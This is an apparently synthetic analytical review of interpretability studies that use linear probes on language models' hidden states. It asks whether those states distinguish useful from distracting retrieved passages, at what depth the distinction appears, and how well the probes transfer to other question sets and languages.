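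Jin and colleagues do not state what share of the passages in this test were useful. They trained on pairs of one useful and one distracting passage, which suggests that the test was evenly split too. If so, the NoisyRetrieval score of 0.60 is what an uninformed probe would get by calling 75% of passages useful. The 0.71 on Natural Questions is slightly too high for any uninformed probe, so the random networks may have carried a little information there. But if just 55% of the test passages were useful, an uninformed probe could also score 0.71.

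If the test instead used NoisyRetrieval's full mix of one useful passage to 12 distracting ones, the best score from guessing would be 0.14. To reach 0.60 on a network with random weights, the probe would have to catch, say, 90% of the useful passages while accepting only 9% of the distracting ones. That seems very unlikely, so the test probably used a different mix, and the random-weight scores are probably close to chance. If so, the trained networks beat a near-chance baseline by 0.17 to 0.39.

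The gap makes it very unlikely that the probe solves the task by itself or that the embeddings already contain the answer, but it doesn't show what the trained layers add. In a random network, the last token's hidden state is roughly a scrambled sum of contributions from the words in the prompt. A linear probe can detect particular words from this sum, but it can't detect whether the same word occurs in both the question and the passage, because that depends on the two words jointly. Trained attention heads can make that comparison, so word matching would produce the same gap as a real judgement of usefulness.

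### The prompt without its question

Useful passages might also have a recognisable style. They could be longer than the others, for example, or contain more names and dates. A probe that relied on style would have no need of the question. Jin and colleagues' tests with the question deleted or moved, described earlier for Natural Questions, covered all three question sets, and the question-first prompts came in two versions. The table gives top-30% recall at layer 15 (random selection would give about 0.30):

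| Question set | Passage, then question | No question | Question after the instructions, then passage | Question before the instructions, then passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyRetrieval | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Without the question, recall is close to chance. It is 0.36 on both real sets, so the probe may be using a small style cue, but a cue that small could not explain a recall of 0.96.

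The probe had never trained on prompts without a question, so the unfamiliar format could have affected its predictions. The question-first prompts partly address this objection, because they were also unfamiliar and recall on them was still 0.68 to 0.84. On the real sets, they also end with "Answer:", as the prompts without a question do. A new probe trained on prompts without questions might find a style cue that this probe didn't use, but that would not change what the original probe relies on.

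Jin and colleagues take the question-first results as evidence that the probe is robust to the format of the prompt. That is fair for NoisyRetrieval, but on TriviaQA, a filter with this probe would discard about 30% of the useful passages in question-first prompts instead of 4%. The probe still works far above chance when the passage comes last instead of the question, so it isn't tied to one exact ending of the prompt. Training a probe on question-first prompts would show how much of the loss comes from the change of format.

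### Shared words as an explanation

Deleting the question removes both the passage's usefulness and its word overlap with the question, so the test cannot show whether a probe detects usefulness or overlap.

NoisyRetrieval doesn't help to separate usefulness from word overlap. The useful passage contains all five attributes in the question, and even the hardest distractor contains only four, so a program that counted matching words would always rank the useful passage first. The near-perfect recall at level 4 shows impressive precision, because the probe picks up a difference of one word in a long passage, but doing so doesn't require understanding which passage answers the question.

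The hard version of Natural Questions is better evidence. Its distractors were chosen with a search score that tends to favour passages similar to the question, even when they don't contain the answer. For example, a passage can closely resemble a question about who burned his guitar at Monterey without naming anyone. The probe's recall of 0.94 to 0.97 on this version suggests that it uses more than rough similarity. However, Jin and colleagues don't report a baseline that ranks the same passages by the number of words they share with the question, keeps the top 30%, and measures how many useful ones remain. The probe's 0.95 would be much less interesting if this baseline reached 0.90 than if it reached 0.50.

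A related case shows how much of a probe's performance surface wording can account for. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) probed models for whether a question has an answer, using SelfAware, a question set without passages whose unanswerable questions include subjective and philosophical ones. The probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that used only the words of the question, and no language model, reached 0.87.

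The paper then tested a probe trained on SelfAware, using a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on questions with a different surface construction. The AUC was 0.76, and 0.64 when the training and test sets were swapped. So part of the signal went beyond vocabulary, but a much smaller part than 0.97 suggests. For Jin and colleagues, deleting the question rules out a cue in the passage's own vocabulary, but the overlap between passage and question remains untested.

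### Asking for the judgement outright

Asking Llama-3-8B directly whether the passage contained the answer improved the probes' performance only slightly compared with just asking the question. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model sorts passages by relevance without being told to.

The ordinary prompts weren't entirely neutral, though. For the two real question sets, the instruction was to answer "if you can find the required information", and the NoisyRetrieval prompt had a similar condition. Both sides of the comparison raised the possibility that the answer was missing, so the test can't show what happens with a prompt that assumes the answer is there.

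Slobodkin and colleagues tested that case with a plain prompt that didn't mention that the question might be unanswerable, and the probe scored almost as well as it did with the hint. They used older models and probed only the last layer, but together the two experiments make it unlikely that the signal exists only because the prompt asks for it.

### Probes on other question sets

A probe might also learn the peculiarities of one question set. When Jin and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on TriviaQA, and vice versa, recall with Llama-3-8B was about 0.9. They call this decent but somewhat unstable, and list generalisation among the limitations of their method. The test rules out a probe that works only on its own training set, but it is fairly easy because both sets consist of short factual questions. They don't report a test of transfer between NoisyRetrieval and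 the real sets, which would have been harder.

Lavi and colleagues retrained the kind of classifier that Slobodkin and colleagues had used, this time on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and got worse results over a wider range of question sets. Each of their four sets had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples. The classifier caught about 87% of the unanswerable questions on the set it was trained on, but this recall fell by an average of 30.2% on the other sets.

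Lavi and colleagues also tried a simpler detector. They subtracted the average hidden state of the answerable examples from that of the unanswerable ones, then scored each new example by how far its hidden state extends along the resulting direction. To choose the layer and token, they added each candidate direction to the model's hidden state and kept the one that most increased the probability of declining to answer. The chosen layers were near the middle of the network. This detector was slightly worse than the trained classifier on the question set it was built from, with a recall of about 82% to 84%, but lost only 7.4% on the others. One possible reason is that a trained classifier gives weight to any feature that helps on its training set, including accidental ones, while a difference of averages has less freedom to do so. By F1, however, the classifier transferred better to MuSiQue.

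The cut-off caused part of the transfer problem. The direction separated answerable from unanswerable examples on every question set, but the score dividing the two groups changed from set to set. After Lavi and colleagues reset the cut-off for each new set, the direction performed within 2.6% of directions derived from that set. They did not reset the classifier's cut-off, so some of the classifier's 30.2% loss may also come from a misplaced cut-off.

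Jin and colleagues' probe keeps the top 30% of passages for each question, so it needs no fixed cut-off. Raising or lowering all of a question's scores equally doesn't change which passages are kept. That may be one reason the probe lost only about 0.1 of recall on a new question set. The similarity of the two question sets and the leniency of top-30% recall probably helped as well.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that probes transferred just as unevenly in Gemma 2. Linear probes trained on SQuAD were 85% to 90% accurate on that dataset. At one layer the same probes also did well on equations with an undefined variable, but they did badly at predicting whether the model would know a given celebrity's age. Celebrity questions test the model's memory rather than its use of the text in front of it, so this failure is less worrying for retrieval.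 When the researchers trained on a set of yes/no questions instead, performance on the other sets was often considerably worse. They suggest this happened because the unanswerable examples in that set were all made the same way, by pairing a question with the context of a similar one.

Distracting passages also usually come from a single search system's results. A probe trained on one system's mistakes may not detect another's. Jin and colleagues note that fitting a linear probe takes little data, so retraining it for each new collection is feasible, as long as someone can label the useful passages there.

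## How deep in the network the distinction appears

Jin and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving between layers 10 and 15, and they discard passages at layer 13. Other researchers place the distinction later, mostly in the second half of the network, and Yeh and Li report that useful and distracting passages never separate completely. Depth matters because a filter that has to run 25 of a model's 32 layers saves little computation. It is also a clue to what the probe detects. Matching the words of a question to those of a passage probably takes few layers, so shared words are a less convincing explanation for a distinction that develops late.

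### Human relevance grades in six models

Bernardelle and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of six instruction-trained models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used human grades from 0 to 3 for passages on 54 web-search questions as labels, and prompted the models to grade on the same scale.

The probes' agreement with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, was weakest in the early layers, generally rose through the middle of the network, and was usually highest in the middle-to-late or late layers. A few unusual questions could produce this pattern in an average, so the researchers also found, for each question, the layer whose probe agreed best with the human grades on that question's passages. These best layers were concentrated in the second half of the network. They were more spread out when only grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant.

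The table shows each probe's kappa at the layer that did best on the validation questions, next to the kappa of the grades that the same model wrote when it answered the prompt.

| Model | Probe, grades 1–3 relevant | Written grade, grades 1–3 relevant | Probe, grades 2–3 relevant | Written grade, grades 2–3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
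| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

These scores are modest. A probe with a kappa of 0.35 that labels 32% of the passages relevant, the same share as the human assessors, would find about 56% of the relevant passages, compared with 32% for random choice. The scores also vary across the five groups of test questions, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.11 under the looser definition, so a gap of a few hundredths between two models means little.

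### Probes against the models' own verdicts

For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probe agreed with the assessors much better than the model's written grades did. For Qwen2.5, the reverse was true on every measure. For the two newer Qwen models, the probe did slightly better than the written grades under the looser definition and worse under the stricter one.

Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that a model's internal estimate of relevance can be better than the grade it writes, because biases such as a tendency to give high grades distort its answer. Their counts of the written grades support at least the claim that such biases exist. The assessors gave 15% of the passages a grade of 2 or 3. Qwen2.5 gave those grades to 17%, but Llama and Gemma gave them to 53% and Aya to 58%.

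Calling too many passages relevant limits a model's kappa, no matter how well it orders them. If Aya calls 58% of passages clearly relevant and only 15% are, it must be wrong about at least 43% of all passages, and its kappa cannot exceed about 0.22. The corresponding limits for Llama and Gemma are about 0.27 and 0.26. The probe avoids this problem because it learns from its training labels how often assessors consider a passage relevant. For Aya, the probe's kappa is 0.24, which is higher than the written grades could reach while calling 58% of passages clearly relevant.

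For these three models, the comparison shows that the written grades are too generous, but it can't show that the models rank passages worse in their replies than in their hidden states. A fairer test would rank the passages by the probability the model gives to a high grade, then accept the same share of passages as the assessors did.

Qwen2.5's written grades beat a linear probe on any single layer that the validation questions would have picked. They also beat the oracle probe, whose layer the researchers chose using the test questions. The model's output therefore carried information about relevance that a weighted sum of one hidden state did not recover, so a weak probe score at some layer does not prove that the network lacks the distinction there.

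The researchers also used the two sets of labels to rank the search systems from the original evaluation. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probe's labels matched the overall ranking from human grades better than the written grades did. At the very top of the ranking, the results were less consistent, and the written grades were sometimes closer to the human ranking.

### Probes trained in one language and tested in another

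Bernardelle and colleagues ran a second experiment on questions and Wikipedia passages in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. Each language had 250 questions, each with one relevant and one non-relevant passage. Probes trained in one language and tested in the others did worse than probes trained and tested in the same language, but they still recovered some of the signal, and their scores improved in deeper layers. Same-language probes tended to peak in the last sixth of the network, while the transferred probes peaked anywhere in the second half.

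This result rules out a probe that relies on the vocabulary of one language. Bernardelle and colleagues also argue against surface overlap between question and passage, which they say would have produced a transferable signal much earlier in the network. Transfer alone doesn't rule out overlap, because each question is in the same language as its passage. The two can share words in Telugu as easily as in English, and a network could encode the amount of overlap the same way in both. The depth at which the signal appears is better evidence against word matching, but this depends on an assumption about how many layers word matching takes. The test is also small, with about 50 questions per language.

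### Random passages, large shifts and refusals

Yeh and Li first plotted the hidden states. They took 200 questions from each of four question sets and ran each question without a passage, then with a single useful, distracting or random one. They saved the last prompt token's hidden state after the final layer and reduced these states to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

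In the instruction-trained models, adding a random passage to the prompt moved the hidden state far from where it was without a passage, while adding a useful passage moved it only a little. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a random passage contributes nothing.

The more the passage shifted the hidden states, the more often the model declined to answer. Yeh and Li measured the shift by the cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the passage. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and a lower value means a larger shift. The table shows how Gemma3-27B replied to the TriviaQA questions that it answers correctly without any passage.

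| Passage in the prompt | Base model: correct | Base model: wrong | Base model: declined | Instruction-trained: correct | Instruction-trained: wrong | Instruction-trained: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The instruction-trained model declined less often when given distracting passages than when given random ones, and it answered wrongly in 30% of cases with distracting passages. The two versions of Llama 4 differed less. With random passages, its instruction-trained version declined 59% of these questions and its base version declined 1%.

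Yeh and Li conclude that the models internally recognise a context as uninformative and shift into a refusal mode. The final layer is a poor place to test this, because its hidden state directly sets the probabilities of the first output word. Refusals and answers usually begin with different words, so a model about to refuse will have a different final hidden state whatever led it to refuse. The shift in that layer is therefore largely another measurement of the refusal.

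In the base models, the shift for random passages largely disappeared. This could mean that base models do not represent the difference between passages, or that they represent it but answer from memory anyway.

Probe results on base models support this second possibility. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 models to predict whether the five passages in a prompt were sufficient to answer the question, insufficient, or conflicting. They replaced the names in the passages with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory. On the base version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the probe was 75% accurate, where chance is 33%. The model's own replies were correct 29% to 36% of the time. On the instruction-trained version, the probe was 78% accurate, and its accuracy varied across layers in nearly the same way.

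A probe trained on the base version did not work on the instruction-trained versions, and probes trained on those did not work on the base version. Instruction training seems to have changed how this model encodes the state of the evidence, but to have had little effect on how well a probe can decode it or how deep in the network it can do so. Gemma3-27B may behave differently because it is far larger, but the lack of a shift in its base model is not evidence that the distinction is missing.

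### Llama 4 at four layers

To see where in the network the differences arise, Yeh and Li drew the same plots at several depths. For Llama 4 they show layers 12, 23, 35 and 46, which are 25%, 48%, 73% and 96% of the way through the model's 48 layers. The layer count comes from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

At layer 12, prompts with useful, distracting and random passages largely overlapped. By layer 23, those with random passages had formed their own cluster. Prompts with useful and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and were still only partly separated at the end. Yeh and Li infer that models can easily detect a gross mismatch between question and passage, but need deep processing to tell a useful passage from a distracting one, and even then do so imperfectly.

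Only four layers are shown, so the depth at which passages separate is known only roughly. Random passages could have separated anywhere between layers 13 and 23. The order of separation is more convincing than the layer numbers, and it is what one would expect if the film trivia from the Monterey example is easier to rule out than the programme notes.

In the early layers, prompts with no passage lay far from every prompt that had one, but by layer 46 the prompts with useful passages had moved close to them. Yeh and Li attribute this to later layers relying increasingly on what the model has memorised rather than on what it has just read. For questions the model can answer from memory, a simpler explanation is that both prompts lead to the same answer and the final layers prepare its first word.

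They found the same closeness for questions the model could not answer by itself, and took it to mean that useful passages often don't influence the hidden states enough. However, the instruction-trained Gemma3-27B answered 65% of such TriviaQA questions correctly once it had a useful passage, so a shift that looked small in the plot was enough to change the answer in most cases.

### What a two-dimensional plot can miss

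PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they relate to usefulness. For example, hidden states might differ mainly by the topic of the question, with a standard deviation of 10 along each of two directions. Along a third direction, useful passages might move them up by 1 and distracting ones down by 1, with other influences adding a standard deviation of 0.3. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show only the two topic directions, so the useful and distracting points would look thoroughly mixed, but a probe that reads the third direction would make fewer than one error in a thousand.

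*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on how models pick answers to multiple-choice questions, gives this as a reason to follow up PCA plots with linear probes.

Yeh and Li trained some probes, which they report in an appendix. They first reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers with PCA and rescaled it to length 1. They computed each probe's accuracy and the average distance of the points from its boundary, which is large when the two groups lie far apart.

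Their results for prompts without a passage and prompts with a useful one show how misleading closeness can be. These two groups sit near each other in the final-layer plots, and Yeh and Li predicted that a probe would find them hard to separate. The probe separated them with an accuracy of about 95% to 100%. Yeh and Li point to the small average distance, 0.24 to 0.53 against 0.44 to 0.78 for random passages, and describe the groups as separable but close. That is a fair description of the geometry. For the question of whether the information is decodable, however, the accuracy is what counts, and it was nearly perfect. (The probe may only have detected that one prompt contains a passage and the other does not, which is an easy distinction.)

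The appendix also compares useful with random passages in an early layer, where the two groups overlapped in the plots. The probe's accuracy was 49% to 63% for Gemma3-27B, 62% to 70% for Llama 4 and 64% to 77% for Qwen3-Next-80B, depending on the question set. Yeh and Li count this as low separability. If the two groups were equally large, though, the scores for Llama 4 and Qwen3 are clearly above chance, so the layer already contained some of the distinction that the plots did not show. The reduction to 16 numbers could have removed more of it, because, like the plots, it keeps only the directions with the most variation.

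None of the five comparisons in the appendix uses a probe trained to separate useful from distracting passages when each appears alone, which would be the most direct test of the disagreement. The claim that the two stay mixed until layer 35 therefore rests on the plots. Jin and colleagues' probes are better evidence on that point because they use thousands of numbers instead of two, but they were trained on other models, so Llama 4 may still separate the two later.

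### The claims side by side

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Relevance Emerges*, ranked passages by how strongly the question's tokens attended to them at each layer, and found that the middle layers gave the best rankings. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports the best layers for probes that predict whether a model will make up its answer. The table leaves this study out because its probes predict a different label, but it is relevant to how to count layers.

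| Study | Model | Distinction tested | Measure | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Useful or distracting | Top-30% recall levels off | 10–15 of 32 | 31–47% |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Useful or distracting | Top-30% recall levels off | 10–15 of 80 | 13–19% |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | Six models, 4–9 billion parameters | Relevant or not, by human grade | Highest kappa for each question | Varies | Mostly 50–100% |
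| Yeh and Li | Llama 4 | Random or any other passage | Visible gap in a two-dimensional plot | By 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Yeh and Li | Llama 4 | Useful or distracting | Partial gap in a two-dimensional plot | About 35 of 48 | About 73% |
| Huq and colleagues | Most of 16 models, up to 32 billion parameters | Sufficient, insufficient or conflicting passages | Highest accuracy | Varies | Middle to upper middle |
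| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | More or less relevant, from attention | Best ranking | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | More or less relevant, from attention | Best ranking | 18 of 36 | 50% |

Only Jin and colleagues place the distinction before the middle of the network, and the gap is very wide for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Counting layers differently

Layer number and relative depth can give different pictures when models differ in size, since layer 13 is 41% of the way through one Llama 3 model and 16% of the way through another. This cannot explain the gap between Jin and colleagues and Bernardelle and colleagues. Both groups probed Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers (version 3 in one case and 3.1 in the other), so a given layer number corresponds to the same relative depth in both studies.

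The evidence conflicts on whether absolute layer number, relative depth or distance from the last layer best predicts where to probe a new model. Jin and colleagues found the same absolute layers in a small and a large model. Huq and colleagues found the best layer at a broadly similar relative depth regardless of model size, although OLMo-3.1-32B, their largest model, peaked unusually early. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* supports counting back from the last layer. Its median best layers in three Qwen3 models were 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64. These are at 68%, 69% and 83% of the depth, but always 9 to 11 layers before the last. The distance varied more across question sets, from 9 to 15 layers.

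For an 80-layer model, these rules give layer 13, somewhere past layer 40, and about layer 70. They may not all describe the same thing, because Jin and colleagues report where the curve stops rising, while the others report where it is highest.

### Where a curve levels off and where it peaks

A probe's score can level off early in the network and still peak in a late layer. If the score is flat from 41% of the depth onwards, apart from small random variation between layers, the best layer for any given question is equally likely to be anywhere in that flat stretch. About 85% of the best layers would then fall in the second half of the network. Bernardelle and colleagues' count of best layers would therefore look much the same whether the score levelled off early or rose steadily.

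The average probe scores generally rise through the middle layers, so flat curves are probably not the full explanation. But counting which layers score best gives weak evidence that the distinction appears late. Reporting the first layer whose probe scores within, say, 0.02 of the best would be more useful.

### Recall against kappa

The choice of metric also affects how deep in the network the distinction seems to appear, because top-30% recall levels off once a probe is fairly good, even if the probe keeps improving at later layers. Suppose each question has one useful passage and 12 distracting ones, and the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of the same width. At layer 13, useful passages score on average 2.3 standard deviations higher than distracting ones, so if the probe keeps four passages, recall is about 0.95. If the gap grows to 3.3 standard deviations at some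 later layer, recall rises only to about 0.995, which looks like a plateau on a plot. But the share of questions for which the useful passage ranks first rises from about 72% to about 93%.

A kappa of 0.35 is well below the maximum of 1, so it can still rise with such improvements. That makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a rough distinction may be available by layer 13 and become finer in later layers. The rough distinction may be enough for discarding passages, since the filter only has to keep the useful passage.

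But the metric cannot explain the difference in probe performance. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a kappa of 0.35 on the web-search passages corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation. A probe that good would reach a top-30% recall of only about 0.65 on the one-in-13 task, far below the 0.92 to 1.00 that Jin and colleagues measured. Their classification problem must have been easier, or their labels cleaner.

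### Labels, distractors and prompts

The labels are a likely reason. Jin and colleagues' useful passages contain the answer to a short factual question, and their distracting passages do not. Grading the web-search passages takes finer judgement, and people will draw the line between "related" and "relevant" in different places. Inconsistent labels limit how well a probe can agree with them, which would lower kappa at every layer but would not by itself move the peak to a later layer.

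Harder distractors could make the distinction appear in later layers. The best evidence is Yeh and Li's observation that random passages separate in earlier layers than distracting ones, which fits the idea that finer distinctions take more layers. Jin and colleagues' results neither confirm nor contradict this, because their recall is so close to its ceiling that it would hide any improvement in later layers.

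Bernardelle and colleagues' two definitions of relevance come close to a direct test of whether harder distinctions appear in later layers. The stricter definition counts merely related passages as negatives, which makes the negatives harder to tell from relevant passages. Under it, kappa fell for every model and the best layers became more spread out, with no clear shift towards later ones. The share of relevant passages also roughly halved, which can change kappa without any change in the hidden states. The wider spread could also be noise, since each question has fewer relevant passages from which to judge a layer.

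The prompts also differ, and nobody has tested whether this affects depth. Jin and colleagues put the question after the passage and end with "Answer:", so the question comes just before the final tokens. The relevance prompt that Bernardelle and colleagues print for their multilingual experiment puts the question first, then the passage, then several sentences on how to judge intent and trustworthiness and how to format the score. The expected output differs too. If the model will output a relevance grade, it is useful for the late layers to keep a verdict on the passage in the last hidden state. If it will output an answer such as "Jimi Hendrix", the late layers have to produce that name, and the verdict that helped to find it may fade.

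Running the web-search passages through both prompts and scoring every layer with both top-30% recall and kappa would be an easy way to check this last difference. It would also separate the effect of the metric from that of the labels.

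## Finding the useful passage among many

Most of the probes described so far use prompts with one passage and one question. Their results don't establish how well a model finds the useful passage when the prompt contains several, because choosing among passages is a different task.

### Judging one passage and choosing among several

An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the passages in a prompt. If each passage is a single token, and a head gives the useful passage a score of 3 and every distracting passage a score of 2, the useful passage gets 73% of the weight with one distractor and 18% with 12. The head still ranks the useful passage first, but with 12 distractors most of what it passes on comes from them, an effect that can't be seen in a prompt with a single passage.

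Choosing may also rely on different parts of the network. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B short lists and then asked, for example, which item was a fruit. They found a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that direct the last tokens' attention to the matching item. Blocking 79 of these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. (The starting point is 100% because they kept only lists that the model had handled correctly.)

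When the model was asked whether the list contained any item of a given kind, the same search found 21 heads, and blocking them left accuracy at 98.6%. Checking whether an item is present and picking it out therefore seem to depend on different components in this model. These tasks resemble judging a passage alone and choosing among passages, respectively, though short list items are much simpler than passages.

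The order of the prompt also affected where the matching happened. When the question came before the list, each item's hidden states encoded whether it matched, but when the question came after, the model did the matching at the end of the prompt. Most prompts in probing studies end with the question, so in those prompts the model may never compute separately whether each passage is useful.

In *MoE-Context*, Navale (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 120 questions, each asking for one value from one settings file. The full prompt held 16 blocks of text (eight settings files and eight test logs). The model answered 93 questions correctly with all 16 blocks in view and 119 with only the needed block. When it judged each block separately and answered from the one it rated most likely to be needed, it got 80 right. Choosing the block by a linear probe's scores instead of the model's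 own yes-or-no scores raised the count to 110.

Judging blocks separately can work better or worse than using a crowded prompt, depending on how the researcher reads the judgements. The probe's success is also less impressive because simply picking the block that shared the most words with the question found the right one every time. On questions about the test logs, the probe trained on settings files ranked the needed block first only 16 times out of 120, while the model's own scores did so 61 times.

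### A probe for the position of the useful passage

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, trained probes on prompts in which the candidates compete, and believed they were the first to use probes to compare what a model encodes about a long context with what it answers. They used two tasks:

- Key-value pairs. The prompt lists 100 pairs of long random identifiers, gives the first half of one pair and asks for the second half.
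- Documents. The prompt contains 30 documents and a question. One document contains the answer, and the other 29 are related to the question but don't contain it.

They put the target at one of 11 positions, namely the first place and then every tenth of the way through the list. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the position from the last prompt token's hidden state $h$. Such a probe has one set of weights for each position and turns the 11 sums into probabilities:

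$$P(\text{position } j) = \frac{e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{11} e^{w_m \cdot h + b_m}}$$

A guess would be right 9% of the time. The models were the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and each task used 110,000 prompts.

On the key-value pairs, the probe's accuracy rose with each layer and was almost perfect by layer 13, although pairs in the middle of the list took more layers to locate. On the documents, the probe was best at locating targets at the start or end of the prompt. Targets in the middle took more layers, and the probe's accuracy on them fell again after its peak. In both tasks, the probe at the best layer was more accurate than the model's own answers at every target position. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the models encode where the target is but do not always use that information when they answer.

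Comparing the probe's overall accuracy with the model's gives only indirect evidence about the prompts the model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly. A probe that is right on 99 of the prompts must be right on at least 39 of the 40 the model gets wrong, but a probe that is right on 80 might be right on only 20 of them. The conclusion is therefore strong for the key-value pairs, where the probe is near perfect, and weaker for the documents.

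Lu and colleagues also ran longer prompts of 35 to 50 documents. For each position of the useful document, they compared the layer where the probe's accuracy peaked with the share of questions the model answered correctly. The model answered fewer questions correctly at positions where the probe peaked in a later layer (p < 0.00005). They infer that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it finds the document in an earlier layer.

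That inference is plausible, but each data point is a position, not a question. Documents in the middle are slower to locate and harder to use, and a third factor, such as attention that favours the ends of the prompt, could cause both. Comparing right and wrong answers for targets in the same position would test the inference more directly.

Their last analysis applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of intermediate layers, which shows how probable the right answer would be if the network stopped there. In prompts with 30 documents, that probability barely rose before layer 20, while probe accuracy for most document positions peaked around layer 18. The document's location thus becomes decodable shortly before the answer starts to emerge, which is consistent with the model first finding the document and then copying from it.

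### What a decoded position shows

A probe that recovers the position of the useful passage may only be detecting where the model attended. When an attention head at the last prompt token attends to the fifteenth document, it can copy information about that document's position in the prompt. The probe could use this information even if the model had computed nothing about whether the document answers the question.

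The identifier in the question appears word for word in exactly one key-value pair, so an attention head that looks for matching text will find the right one. The probe's near-perfect score on these pairs shows only that the network can find a matching string among 100. The documents are a better test of usefulness because all 30 are related to the question, and the probe did less well on them.

The probe's task is also easier than the model's. To answer a key-value question correctly, the model has to reproduce a 36-character identifier exactly, while the probe only has to choose one of 11 positions spaced ten pairs apart. A hidden state that located the target to within three or four pairs would be enough for a perfect probe, but a model relying on it could easily copy the value from a neighbouring pair.

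There is some evidence that models locate items in a list by approximate position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the drinks they love, and asked which items went together. They copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another in which the same position held a different answer. For groups at the start or end of the list, the position encoded in the copied state determined the reply. For groups in the middle, it did so only about 20% of the time, and many of the other replies came from groups near that position.

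Changing the position encoded in the hidden state changes the answer, so it is not just a trace of where attention went. But this encoded position is imprecise in the middle of a list, and the models also rely on the names and objects themselves. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a document's location without being able to answer from it.

### The right value on wrongly answered trials

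Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by probing for the answer itself, and only on trials that the model got wrong. Their prompts assign a word to one label, such as "apple" to KEY1, then a competing word to another, such as "banana" to KEY2, and end by asking what KEY1 is. Filler follows each assignment, and it repeats the competing word 12 times to make the task harder. In a second task, one label receives three words in turn and the model must give the first.

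The possible answers come from a list of about 50 words, so chance is about 2%. The probe reads the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-3B. For each setting, Karim and colleagues trained the probe on 400 trials and tested it on the other 400, counting only the test trials where the model had answered with a wrong word from the list.

| Task | Filler tokens after each assignment | Model's answers correct | Probe on wrong answers, middle layer | Probe on wrong answers, final layer |
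|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two labels | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One label, three words | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One label, three words | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 74% recovery rate is the strongest of the four results. It comes from roughly 200 test trials and is far above chance, so on most of these trials the hidden state still contained the right word when the model produced a wrong one. At twice the distance, the probe recovers the word in 39% of cases. In the other 61%, the model may have lost the information, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

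The probe had only about eight examples of each word in the 400 trials, so its low scores in the middle layer are weak evidence that the word is absent there. The scores do fit the order Lu and colleagues observed, in which the location appears first and the answer appears late.

A drawback of reading the final layer is that the probe's advantage over the model is not very surprising. Like the probe, the model's output layer computes weighted sums of the hidden state, one for every word. But its weights have to serve every possible task, while the probe's are fitted to this one question.

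Provided that the researchers paired the words at random, the hidden state must distinguish the right word from the wrong one in some way that the output layer doesn't use. If "apple" had only been a close second to "banana", a probe that treated all words alike would also have chosen "banana".

Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio, which they call routing efficiency:

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

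$V$ is the right word, $H$ the hidden state and $Y$ the model's choice among the listed words. $I(V;Y)$ is the number of bits of information the choice contains about the right word, and $I(V;H)$ is the number the hidden state contains. The model computes its choice from the hidden state, so the ratio $I(V;Y)/I(V;H)$ can't exceed 1. If a probe's predictions contain more information about the right word than the model's choice does, the ratio is below 1, and the model isn't using all the information in its hidden state.

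For the 74% case, Karim and colleagues estimate at least 0.65 bits for the model's choice and about 3.3 for the probe, out of a possible 5.6. These estimates don't prove there is a gap between the two, because the true value for the model's choice could be higher and the probe's estimate covers only wrongly answered trials, which they call a proxy. The accuracies in the table are easier to interpret.

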